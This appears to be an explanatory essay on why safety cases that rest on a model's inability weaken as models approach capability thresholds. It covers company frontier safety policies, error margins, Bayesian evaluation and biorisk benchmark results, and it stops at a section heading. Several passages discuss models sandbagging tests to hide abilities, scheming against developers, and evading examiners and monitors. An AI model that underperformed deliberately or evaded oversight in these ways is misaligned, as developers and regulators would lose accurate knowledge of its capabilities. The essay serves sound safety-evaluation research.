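# Why safety cases based on a model's inability may fail as dangerous capabilities approach thresholds

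## What an inability-based safety case claims

In an inability argument, a developer claims that an AI model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. This is the simplest reason a developer can give for releasing a model. If a language model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it hardly matters who uses it or what they ask for. AI companies have relied on this argument since they began testing models for catastrophic risks, and several wrote it into their safety policies. Those policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. To make the inability argument, a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, which gets harder as models improve.

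### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965, and the method took hold in energy, petrochemicals and transport in response to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Firms in those sectors had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by showing that it met the design rules. Critics objected that this gave a firm little reason to work out how its own plant might fail. Under a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. The aerospace and defence industries and makers of self-driving cars have since adopted the method.

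According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument is easy to skip, but a safety case must explain why the test results mean that the harm will not happen.

Buhl and colleagues add scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and sketch how the parts might fit together for a chatbot that anyone can use. In their sketch, the developer claims that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year, and argues that the model crosses none of a list of capability red lines. The evidence would be test results, reports from outsiders who probed the model for dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how far users might improve it after release. The developer must write a new case once better prompting,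 add-on software and further training have used up a stated buffer. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

Some critics in the industries where the method originated also think it gives false assurance, because good safety cases are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. After the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on finding failures. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), who discuss his proposal in *Safety Cases*, suggest instead that outside experts write an opposing risk case for each safety case, and that the regulator weigh both.

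It is also unclear how well safety cases transfer to AI from other fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that both of these papers justify safety cases for AI by their use in other safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of AI ability adds new complexity.

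### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might use into four kinds, and illustrate each with a reason to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, just as an infant who cannot yet walk could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, measures around the system stop it, and its users, from doing what it otherwise could, as jail would stop the robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the system could do the harm but argues from its behaviour across a wide range of tests that it won't, as one might argue that the supposed robber is not a thief. In a deference argument, the developer would rely on future AI advisers whose judgement is at least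 as reliable as that of human decision-makers, much as one might rely on the head of a security firm who vouches that the diamond is safe.

They expected developers to move through the four arguments in roughly that order as systems grew more powerful. They rated testing for dangerous abilities, which developers use to support an inability argument, highly for practicality and for the strength of the assurance it can give. They gave it the lowest mark for scalability because they thought a system able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

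An inability argument starts with a red team, people whose job is to think like attackers. The team imagines the model with every restriction removed, as if the developer had published it for anyone to alter, and lists the ways a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. Testing those directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause the catastrophe. The developer then shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at making it succeed.

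Three assumptions still need defending. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns and users build software around it. And the red team must be about as good at thinking up attacks as the people who might attempt one.

If every model capable of the harm would pass the proxy task, then a model that fails the task is not capable of the harm. A pass is inconclusive, because the model might be dangerous or the task might have been too easy.

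An inability argument still holds if someone steals the model or tricks it out of its refusals, because the argument doesn't rely on any safeguard. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because their developers may have few other arguments for safety.

### Why inability came first

For early models the argument was also plausible on its face. A model that does badly on a biology quiz seems unlikely to be able to help build a bioweapon. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues described AI systems as "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment they might plausibly be in. A developer could rely on low test scores, which were easy to get, without proving that its safeguards worked or predicting how the model would behave if given a chance to cause harm. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might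 be about to break* reports a similar view from Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said companies were implicitly using poor results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as their justification.

Some companies have explicitly argued that their models were safe because their capabilities were limited. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety policy, states that "our models' own limitations" had made its releases safe up to then, even without safeguards. Anthropic made this argument a formal requirement in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced its list of fixed tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds.

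Google DeepMind has gone furthest by making inability a standing basis for accepting risk. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities that serious harm would require. The company asks for a safety case by name only once a model has reached a critical level, when it can no longer rely on inability.

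### Knowledge, capability and uplift

The claim that a model cannot do something dangerous is ambiguous, and a developer can test one meaning while the public worries about another. A model has dangerous knowledge if it can supply correct facts about a dangerous subject. It has a dangerous capability if it can carry out a dangerous task, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. It provides uplift if people do better at a dangerous task with the model than with the resources they already had.

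OpenAI's o1-preview illustrates how a model can have knowledge without providing uplift. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024, includes questions that ask the test-taker to fix errors in laboratory instructions. Transformer reported that by September o1-preview had scored 75% on these questions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. The experts reached their score with training and a search engine, so the model gives them almost nothing new on this task. The score doesn't show whether the model would help a novice, who would have to notice that an experiment had gone wrong, describe the fault well enough to ask about it, and then do the work by hand. Written questions don't measure these skills. High scores therefore don't show that a model is dangerous, but they do mean, as Transformer put it, that developers need some other way to prove that it is not.

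Clymer and colleagues switch between these meanings in their examples. Their example of a threat is a terrorist who asks a chatbot for detailed instructions, which is a matter of uplift, but their example of a proxy task is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapons, which tests knowledge. Substituting a knowledge test for a measure of uplift does little harm while the model scores badly, since a model that lacks the facts can hardly pass them on. Once the model scores well, the developer has to measure capability or uplift directly.

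How much the three differ depends on the field. A model with the right tools can run a cyberattack itself, so its capability largely determines the risk. In biology, a person usually still has to do the laboratory work.

### The thresholds and the attackers they assume

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, explains that the policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk. The companies presume that a model past a certain level poses unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place. Pistillo also collects complaints that the levels are loosely defined. For example, reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. An inability argument is meant to show that a model is below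 one of these levels, so loose wording leaves room to dispute whether the argument has succeeded.

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The weapons threshold for ASL-3, introduced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), was the ability to meaningfully assist someone with a basic technical background in creating or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

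The 2026 policy replaces it with two thresholds, both confined to chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns weapons of known kinds and carries over the ASL-3 protections. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The upper threshold has changed more than the lower one. Anthropic's (2026) version history lists a March 2025 threshold about help to moderately resourced state programmes and a May 2026 revision of the novel-weapons wording.

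OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each field it tracks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented ones. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

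Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches a critical level.

For chemical and biological weapons, the current texts compare as follows.

| Threshold | Who the attacker is | What the model would make possible | Point of comparison |
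|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using known weapons with catastrophic potential | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Developing novel weapons without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
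| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known threats | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | No stated baseline |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

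The choice of attacker and baseline changes what a developer has to show. A model that explains standard laboratory technique well may greatly help an undergraduate but not a specialist, so the same model can be over CB-1 and far below CB-2. Uplift is a difference between two conditions, and a company that measured it against whatever AI was already on the market could find that each new model added only a little. Setting the baseline in the past prevents a company from understating uplift this way.

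Thresholds in the other fields focus less on attackers. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical threshold as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For automated AI research, models are measured against the company's own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is probably the cause.

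OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. But OpenAI was still applying the Critical threshold in September.

### The forecast of early 2025

Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops tests of AI safeguards, told Transformer in early 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already reaching the maximum scores on benchmarks. Tests in which experts probe a model by hand were slower and more expensive but still informative. However, several researchers told Transformer that the field should prepare for models to beat those tests too.

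Chan said that the claim that the AI cannot do dangerous things would give way to the claim that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard". This second claim is a safeguard argument, in which the developer concedes that the model may be capable of the harm but argues that protective measures keep the risk acceptable. It needs a different kind of test, one that checks whether the countermeasures work. For example, testers might check whether the model refuses dangerous questions, and whether a second, smaller model monitoring it catches those it fails to refuse.

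Chan thought the industry was "not at all" ready to answer such questions. The tests were rudimentary and had no common standard. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's research director, had written the previous August that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than existing ones.

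## Why the argument weakens as a model nears a threshold

An inability argument depends on a chain of smaller claims, each of which can be slightly wrong. These errors hardly matter when a model is far below a capability threshold. If a model can't find a simple bug in a program, a crude test is enough to show that it won't bring down a power grid. Nearer the threshold, the same errors can add up to more than the remaining distance, so a score below the threshold no longer rules out that the model is above it.

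In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the whole chain for a model that might help with cyberattacks. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood those risks comparatively well.

### The steps from objective to result

The template starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until a test result or a document can support each one. Goemans and colleagues also list what safety engineers call defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

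The objective is a statement about risk, but the tests measure capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that developers use capability because it is easier to measure, and because risk estimates are still too unreliable to base a release decision on. They recommend that a developer decide how much risk it will accept, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. The developer therefore assumes that the risk is acceptable as long as the model stays below the threshold. That would be false if a weaker model could cause the same damage by making attacks larger or more frequent. Goemans and colleagues focus on how much a model raises an attacker's skill, and leave the size and frequency of attacks to later research.

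Next, the developer turns the objective into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't support a basic attack is unlikely to support an advanced one. This assumes that the list of risk models contains the easiest routes to harm, and that what is easy for people is also easy for AI models. But the list could omit a method of attack that a government has kept secret. And an AI model that is poor at routine work but good at something few people can do might fail the basic tests and still be dangerous.

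The list can't include attacks of an entirely new kind, so the developer has to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. But harm might come faster than the developer can respond, commercial pressure would discourage a shutdown, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Monitoring and emergency shutdown are also safeguards, so this branch of the template isn't really an inability argument.

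The developer then picks proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. These are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass marks, researchers would ideally have people at each level of skill attempt the challenges with only internet search to help. The developer then assumes that any model useful in a real attack would score above the pass mark. This assumption fails if the challenges are a poor match for real attacks, if the people in the experiments don't resemble real attackers, or if a developer under pressure to release chooses tasks that the model happens to do badly on.

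A developer can test a model on the same task as an agent working alone, as an agent given hints by a person, or as an assistant to a volunteer. The developer assumes that the settings it tests include the one in which an attacker would get the most from the model. A test in which novices chat with the model would miss an attacker who builds an agent with it, and that agent might be able to do more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

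Finally, the developer reports a score below the pass mark and argues that the testing brought out the model's full abilities. For the most demanding risk models, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort yields little improvement, and to watch public leaderboards for techniques they have missed. But attackers may keep better techniques secret, and a state could fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws. The model might also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this.

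*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives sandbagging more attention because it concerns models that secretly pursue their own goals. The main remedy researchers have proposed is to fine-tune the model on examples of good performance, so that it can't easily pretend to be less capable. But the examples have to come from someone at least as capable as the model, and they have to show a method that suits it. A model that solves physics problems best by running simulations could do worse after training on algebraic solutions.

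### How much room the argument needs

Most of these errors fit into a single condition. Suppose the test scores and the threshold *T* share one scale. Write *s* for the measured score and *e* for the elicitation shortfall, the points that better prompting, tools or fine-tuning would have added. Write *p* for the proxy error, the amount by which the tasks understate the ability that matters in a real attack, and *d* for what the model gains during deployment as users build software around it. The inability argument holds only if

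*s* + *e* + *p* + *d* < *T*

In an invented example, *T* is 80, *e* is 10, *p* is 8 and *d* is 7, so the allowances for error total 25 points. A model that scores 40 might really be as high as 65, so the developer can still rule out that it has reached the threshold. A model that scores 60 might really be as high as 85, so it fails the condition even though its score is 20 points below the threshold.

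| Measured score | Score plus allowances | Does the argument hold? | Total error the argument could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | Yes | Just under 70 points |
| 40 | 65 | Yes | Just under 40 points |
| 55 | 80 | No | Just under 25 points |
| 60 | 85 | No | Just under 20 points |
| 75 | 100 | No | Just under 5 points |

If a model scores 10, the conclusion would still be right even if the errors were more than twice as large as the developer thinks. At 60, the developer would have to show that all the errors together come to less than 20 points, and at 75, less than 5. Rough estimates of the errors are enough for a weak model, but a strong model requires precise estimates that are hard to produce.

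If a model fails the condition, the developer can no longer rule out that it has crossed the threshold, and needs some other argument for releasing it. Such a model isn't necessarily dangerous. The one that scored 60, for example, may really be at 62.

The cautious approach is to add the errors up, because they fall in the same direction and are likely to rise together. An elicitation shortfall is never negative, since better elicitation can only bring out more capability, and testers who underestimate what today's techniques can add will probably underestimate tomorrow's as well. A developer might instead take the square root of the sum of the squared errors, on the grounds that the errors are unlikely all to be at their worst together. That gives 14.6 points, and the model that scored 60 would pass at 74.6, but the method assumes that the errors are independent and as likely to be negative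 as positive.

The allowances may also grow. Balesni and colleagues expect all inability arguments to get harder to make as models take on more complex tasks, partly because the gap between tests and real use is likely to widen and models may learn to sandbag. The shortfall can already be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. On such tasks, the uncertainty in a score can be larger than the progress from one model to the next.

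A traditional safety case covers a design that stays largely fixed until the next certification, so capability gains during deployment are hard to accommodate. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an AI model's capabilities come to light only after training. Its behaviour can also change with new prompts or fine-tuning. A business that builds on another company's model may not know that the supplier has updated it.

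Any inability argument based on tests assumes, according to Balesni and colleagues, that the developer has thought of every relevant dangerous ability and that the tests cover them. If the developer measured the wrong ability, adding a safety margin to the score would not correct the mistake.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a model breaks into a test system once, it can break into that system, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that number of attempts. Success on a proxy task refutes the claim that the model can't do that task, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

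Repeated failures to elicit harmful outputs do limit how often a model is likely to produce them. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. An attack that worked 0.57% of the time would still almost certainly succeed at least once if an attacker ran it automatically 1,000 times. This upper limit also applies only to the kind of prompts that the testers used.

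In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything the model can do. On one benchmark they cite, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

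This argument is about proof, and a developer can often manage with less. If a model scores 10 in the invented example, the developer only needs to know that its ceiling is below 80. Some claims of inability also don't depend on tests. Balesni and colleagues note that anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early text model, was built can conclude that it can't process audio. But the jump from 5% to 71% suggests that a 10-point allowance for elicitation could be far too small.

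Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse, which is the main concern with biological and chemical weapons. People who misuse a model can use only the abilities they manage to elicit, so testers don't have to find the model's ceiling as long as they can elicit more than attackers can. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of what was needed. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. An inability argument about novices and a closed model therefore needs a smaller margin for abilities that testers missed than one about expert teams or an open-weight model.

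*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends, based on the same asymmetry, that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. It also recommends that developers do this testing before release if they will have no control over the model afterward.

Sandbagging makes the asymmetry worse. A wine taster can easily hide an ability to tell two vintages apart, but can't fake that ability for long. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves something similar for AI models. If a model can draw every distinction that its examiner can, and knows how the examiner perceives things, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would, and the examiner's tests won't expose it. A developer who infers inability from behaviour alone is therefore assuming that the model cooperated. The proof is idealised, however, and leaves open whether a real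 model could work out how to do this and whether it would.

### How a test loses its value

A failed test is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule starts from the odds that someone gave to a claim before the test, and multiplies them by how much likelier the result is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds of inability after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if incapable ÷ chance of the result if capable)

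Suppose 95% of incapable models fail a test, and 10% of capable models fail it too, perhaps because of poor elicitation. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 90% sure that the model was incapable.

Now suppose that models in general have improved, so that 90% of those without the dangerous capability pass an easier test, along with 98% of those that have it. A pass favours capability by only 98 to 90, so starting from even odds, the chance that the model is capable rises to just 52%. A pass is barely evidence of danger, but the developer can't use it to argue for safety either. A failure would still favour inability by 5 to 1, but only one in ten incapable models would fail.

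The starting odds also get worse, because the successor to a model just short of the threshold may well be over it, whereas the successor to a model far below it is probably still below. If the odds before testing are 4 to 1 that the new model is capable, a failure on the good test leaves the odds of inability at 9.5 to 4, or about 70%. With even starting odds, the same result would have given 90%.

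Whether 90% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur calculates that if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is safe have to reach 100 to 1. Starting from even odds, two independent failures on the good test would give about 90 to 1, so the developer would need a third. Independent results are hard to get, though. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial.

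Kaur also shows that a clean result can be weak evidence of safety even when a test catches most dangerous models. In one illustration, a test draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean run of that test is stronger evidence of safety than five clean runs of a test that draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. To measure the rate for dangerous models, a developer needs a reference model that definitely has the capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Without it, nobody can say how strongly a clean result supports safety. If no model has yet shown a capability, developers have no reference model for calibrating the test.

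### Objections from safety engineers

In 2026, specialists in safety assurance, the field that safety cases come from, criticised how AI developers and researchers build them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that these cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, and presents it as safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test their planes, but testing is only one part of their safety argument, which they base on decisions they took throughout the design. By that standard, an AI developer would identify the hazards early, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The paper also finds a gap in the template by Goemans and colleagues, which gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

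*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a published inability argument. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer, because this would require both exceptional stealth and some situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and tests suggested that the model lacked them. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

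Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Multiplying the eleven results together under Bayes' rule, as if they were independent, would greatly overstate the evidence.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone concealing anything. The reviewers noted that DeepMind would be working to give its models many of the abilities it was relying on them to lack, because those abilities make a model more useful. They also doubted that behavioural tests could ever be enough to show that a model lacks such abilities. Systems that could cause severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities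 of around one in a billion, and the reviewers said no known method can establish that by testing alone.

The reviewers applied that severe standard as if DeepMind had used the case to approve a release, although they couldn't tell whether it was only a research exercise. DeepMind had also listed many of the weaknesses itself. The finding about the tests still holds under a more lenient standard, because it concerns what the results support.

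In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to apply DeepMind's argument to an imaginary robotics company that wanted the model to write code. They concluded that it was arguably a control argument, because it assumed Google's supervision of the model, which a customer doesn't get. Many of the objections they collected would have defeated an inability argument alone, but mattered less once the imaginary company added monitoring and other controls. They expect that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems. The exercise was a role play, so it can't establish that, but it does show how easily an argument about what a model can't do comes to depend on the safeguards around it.

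### Ways to repair the argument

When a test becomes too easy, evaluators can restore the argument for a while by writing a harder one. But a proxy task must not be harder than the harm it stands for, or a dangerous model could fail it. If a test is so hard that 99% of incapable models and 70% of capable ones fail it, a failure favours inability by only 1.4 to 1. Useful tasks lie between what harmless models can already do and what a real attack requires, and that range shrinks to nothing as models improve. Harder tasks don't solve sandbagging either. They put more pressure on the model, as Mahran observes, but they don't help the examiner tell concealment from weakness.

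A developer can also leave a wider margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to protect against techniques and data that the testers don't have. A wider margin makes the argument more reliable but means it fails sooner. In the invented example, the argument fails once a model scores 55. If the developer lowers the threshold by 10 points, it fails at 45. Better testing makes the argument last longer. If the testers halve the elicitation shortfall to 5, it fails at 60. Even if they removed every error, the argument would still fail at 80, the threshold itself.

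A developer can restore the argument by narrowing its claim, but the argument then supports only the narrower claim. A developer whose model is past CB-1 may still be able to argue that it is well short of CB-2. A safety case that expires after a few months needs a smaller allowance for gains during deployment, although this doesn't help with an open-weight model, which stays in circulation. DeepMind's reviewers similarly asked the company either to limit its headline claim to harm through scheming or to add arguments for the other routes to harm. The developer must still address whatever the narrower claim leaves out. For example, if tests rule out help to novices who use a chatbot, the developer still needs an argument about experts who build agents, because a public release reaches both.

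For biological and chemical weapons, a developer might reply that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. If this reply is right, it supports the argument more strongly than the others do, because the argument would hold even if the model got full marks on every written test.

But whether the reply is right depends on attackers and laboratories, so tests of the model alone can't settle it. The developer needs trials with people to learn whether a model's advice can make up for a lack of practical skill. Without reliable data from such trials, Goemans and colleagues warn, an inability case is less credible. If trials keep showing that novices get stuck even with the model's help, the argument holds again for novices. The reply supports the argument much less for CB-2, which assumes attackers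 who are already skilled and well funded. Strict control of materials might stop both groups, but the developer would then be relying on a safeguard that suppliers and governments run.

A model's lack of means to act may not last. Balesni and colleagues warn against resting an inability argument on it, since a highly autonomous system could acquire those means. OpenAI's Critical threshold already covers a model that completes the whole process through connected equipment. Lack of physical means is also hardly an obstacle to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory work.

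## Benchmarks and elicitation tests

The cheapest evidence developers can get about a model's dangerous capabilities comes from testing the model by itself, without volunteers or a laboratory. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, writing a biology benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough people to give a clear answer costs millions. Rerunning the benchmark on a new model is cheaper still. SecureBio writes such benchmarks and tests models for developers before release, so it has an interest in benchmarks being seen as useful, but it is frank about their faults.

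### What the questions ask

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most used public sets were LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

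FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote LAB-Bench to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants in ordinary biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. One part, ProtocolQA, tests whether the test-taker can spot mistakes inserted into published laboratory protocols. In 2024, o1-preview nearly matched human experts on it. Ho and Berg doubt that the inserted mistakes resemble the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol.

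VCT tests knowledge that is harder to look up. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which are about troubleshooting experiments and often include an image. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 about an AI model of that name, therefore describes VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

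Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% in the figures that Ho and Berg quote, even though the virologists could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. SecureBio now gives 21.6% for the full set. In the version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used, 107 of the 279 questions need no image, and experts scored 21.1% on those. A model that scores three times as high is not three times as good at virology, because a virologist who gets four in five of these questions wrong can still run a laboratory, where she can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

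WMDP is the easiest of these tests to dismiss. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, and Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz. Its creators wanted a tool for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information, and such research doesn't require realistic laboratory problems. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

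### Scores from 2025 to December 2026

SecureBio published VCT in 2025. By then, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already matched the median virologist, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in mid-2026, the model scored about 54%, higher than any individual expert. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's.

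SecureBio also wrote a second version of the test, VCT-v2, that is harder to pass with test-taking shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its original score.

Results on SecureBio's other tests were mixed. Several of these tests date from 2025 and, as SecureBio's *2025 in Review* explains, are not public. The table compares these results with the earlier ones in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The "railfree" versions have no safeguards.

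| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | About 54% | About 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory methods for pathogens that experts chose for their weapons potential | Not a record | Modestly above GPT-6 Astra |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Molecular biology | About 60%, a record at the time | Below GPT-6 Astra |
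| World-Class Biology | Niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | About 68%, a record at the time | Below GPT-6 Astra |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers about them | 82% of the original tools' performance on average | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task (railfree) |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | A record at the time (railfree) | 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra (railfree) |

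SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier models. A developer who looked only at VCT would see steady progress, while one who looked only at World-Class Biology would see a small decline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median human expert on all the knowledge tests, including these two.

SecureBio's scores on the knowledge tests are "refusal-corrected", which means they exclude questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 36% and its refusal-corrected score is 60%. An inability argument concerns the model without its safeguards, so the corrected score is the relevant one, but it doesn't measure how much help an ordinary user would get.

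The correction also assumes that the model would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Without that assumption, the model's score on the whole test in this example could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests, yet scored higher than nearly every other model on the questions they did answer. When a model refuses 90% of the questions, its score reflects only the remaining tenth, which may be the least sensitive questions.

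### What a high score settles

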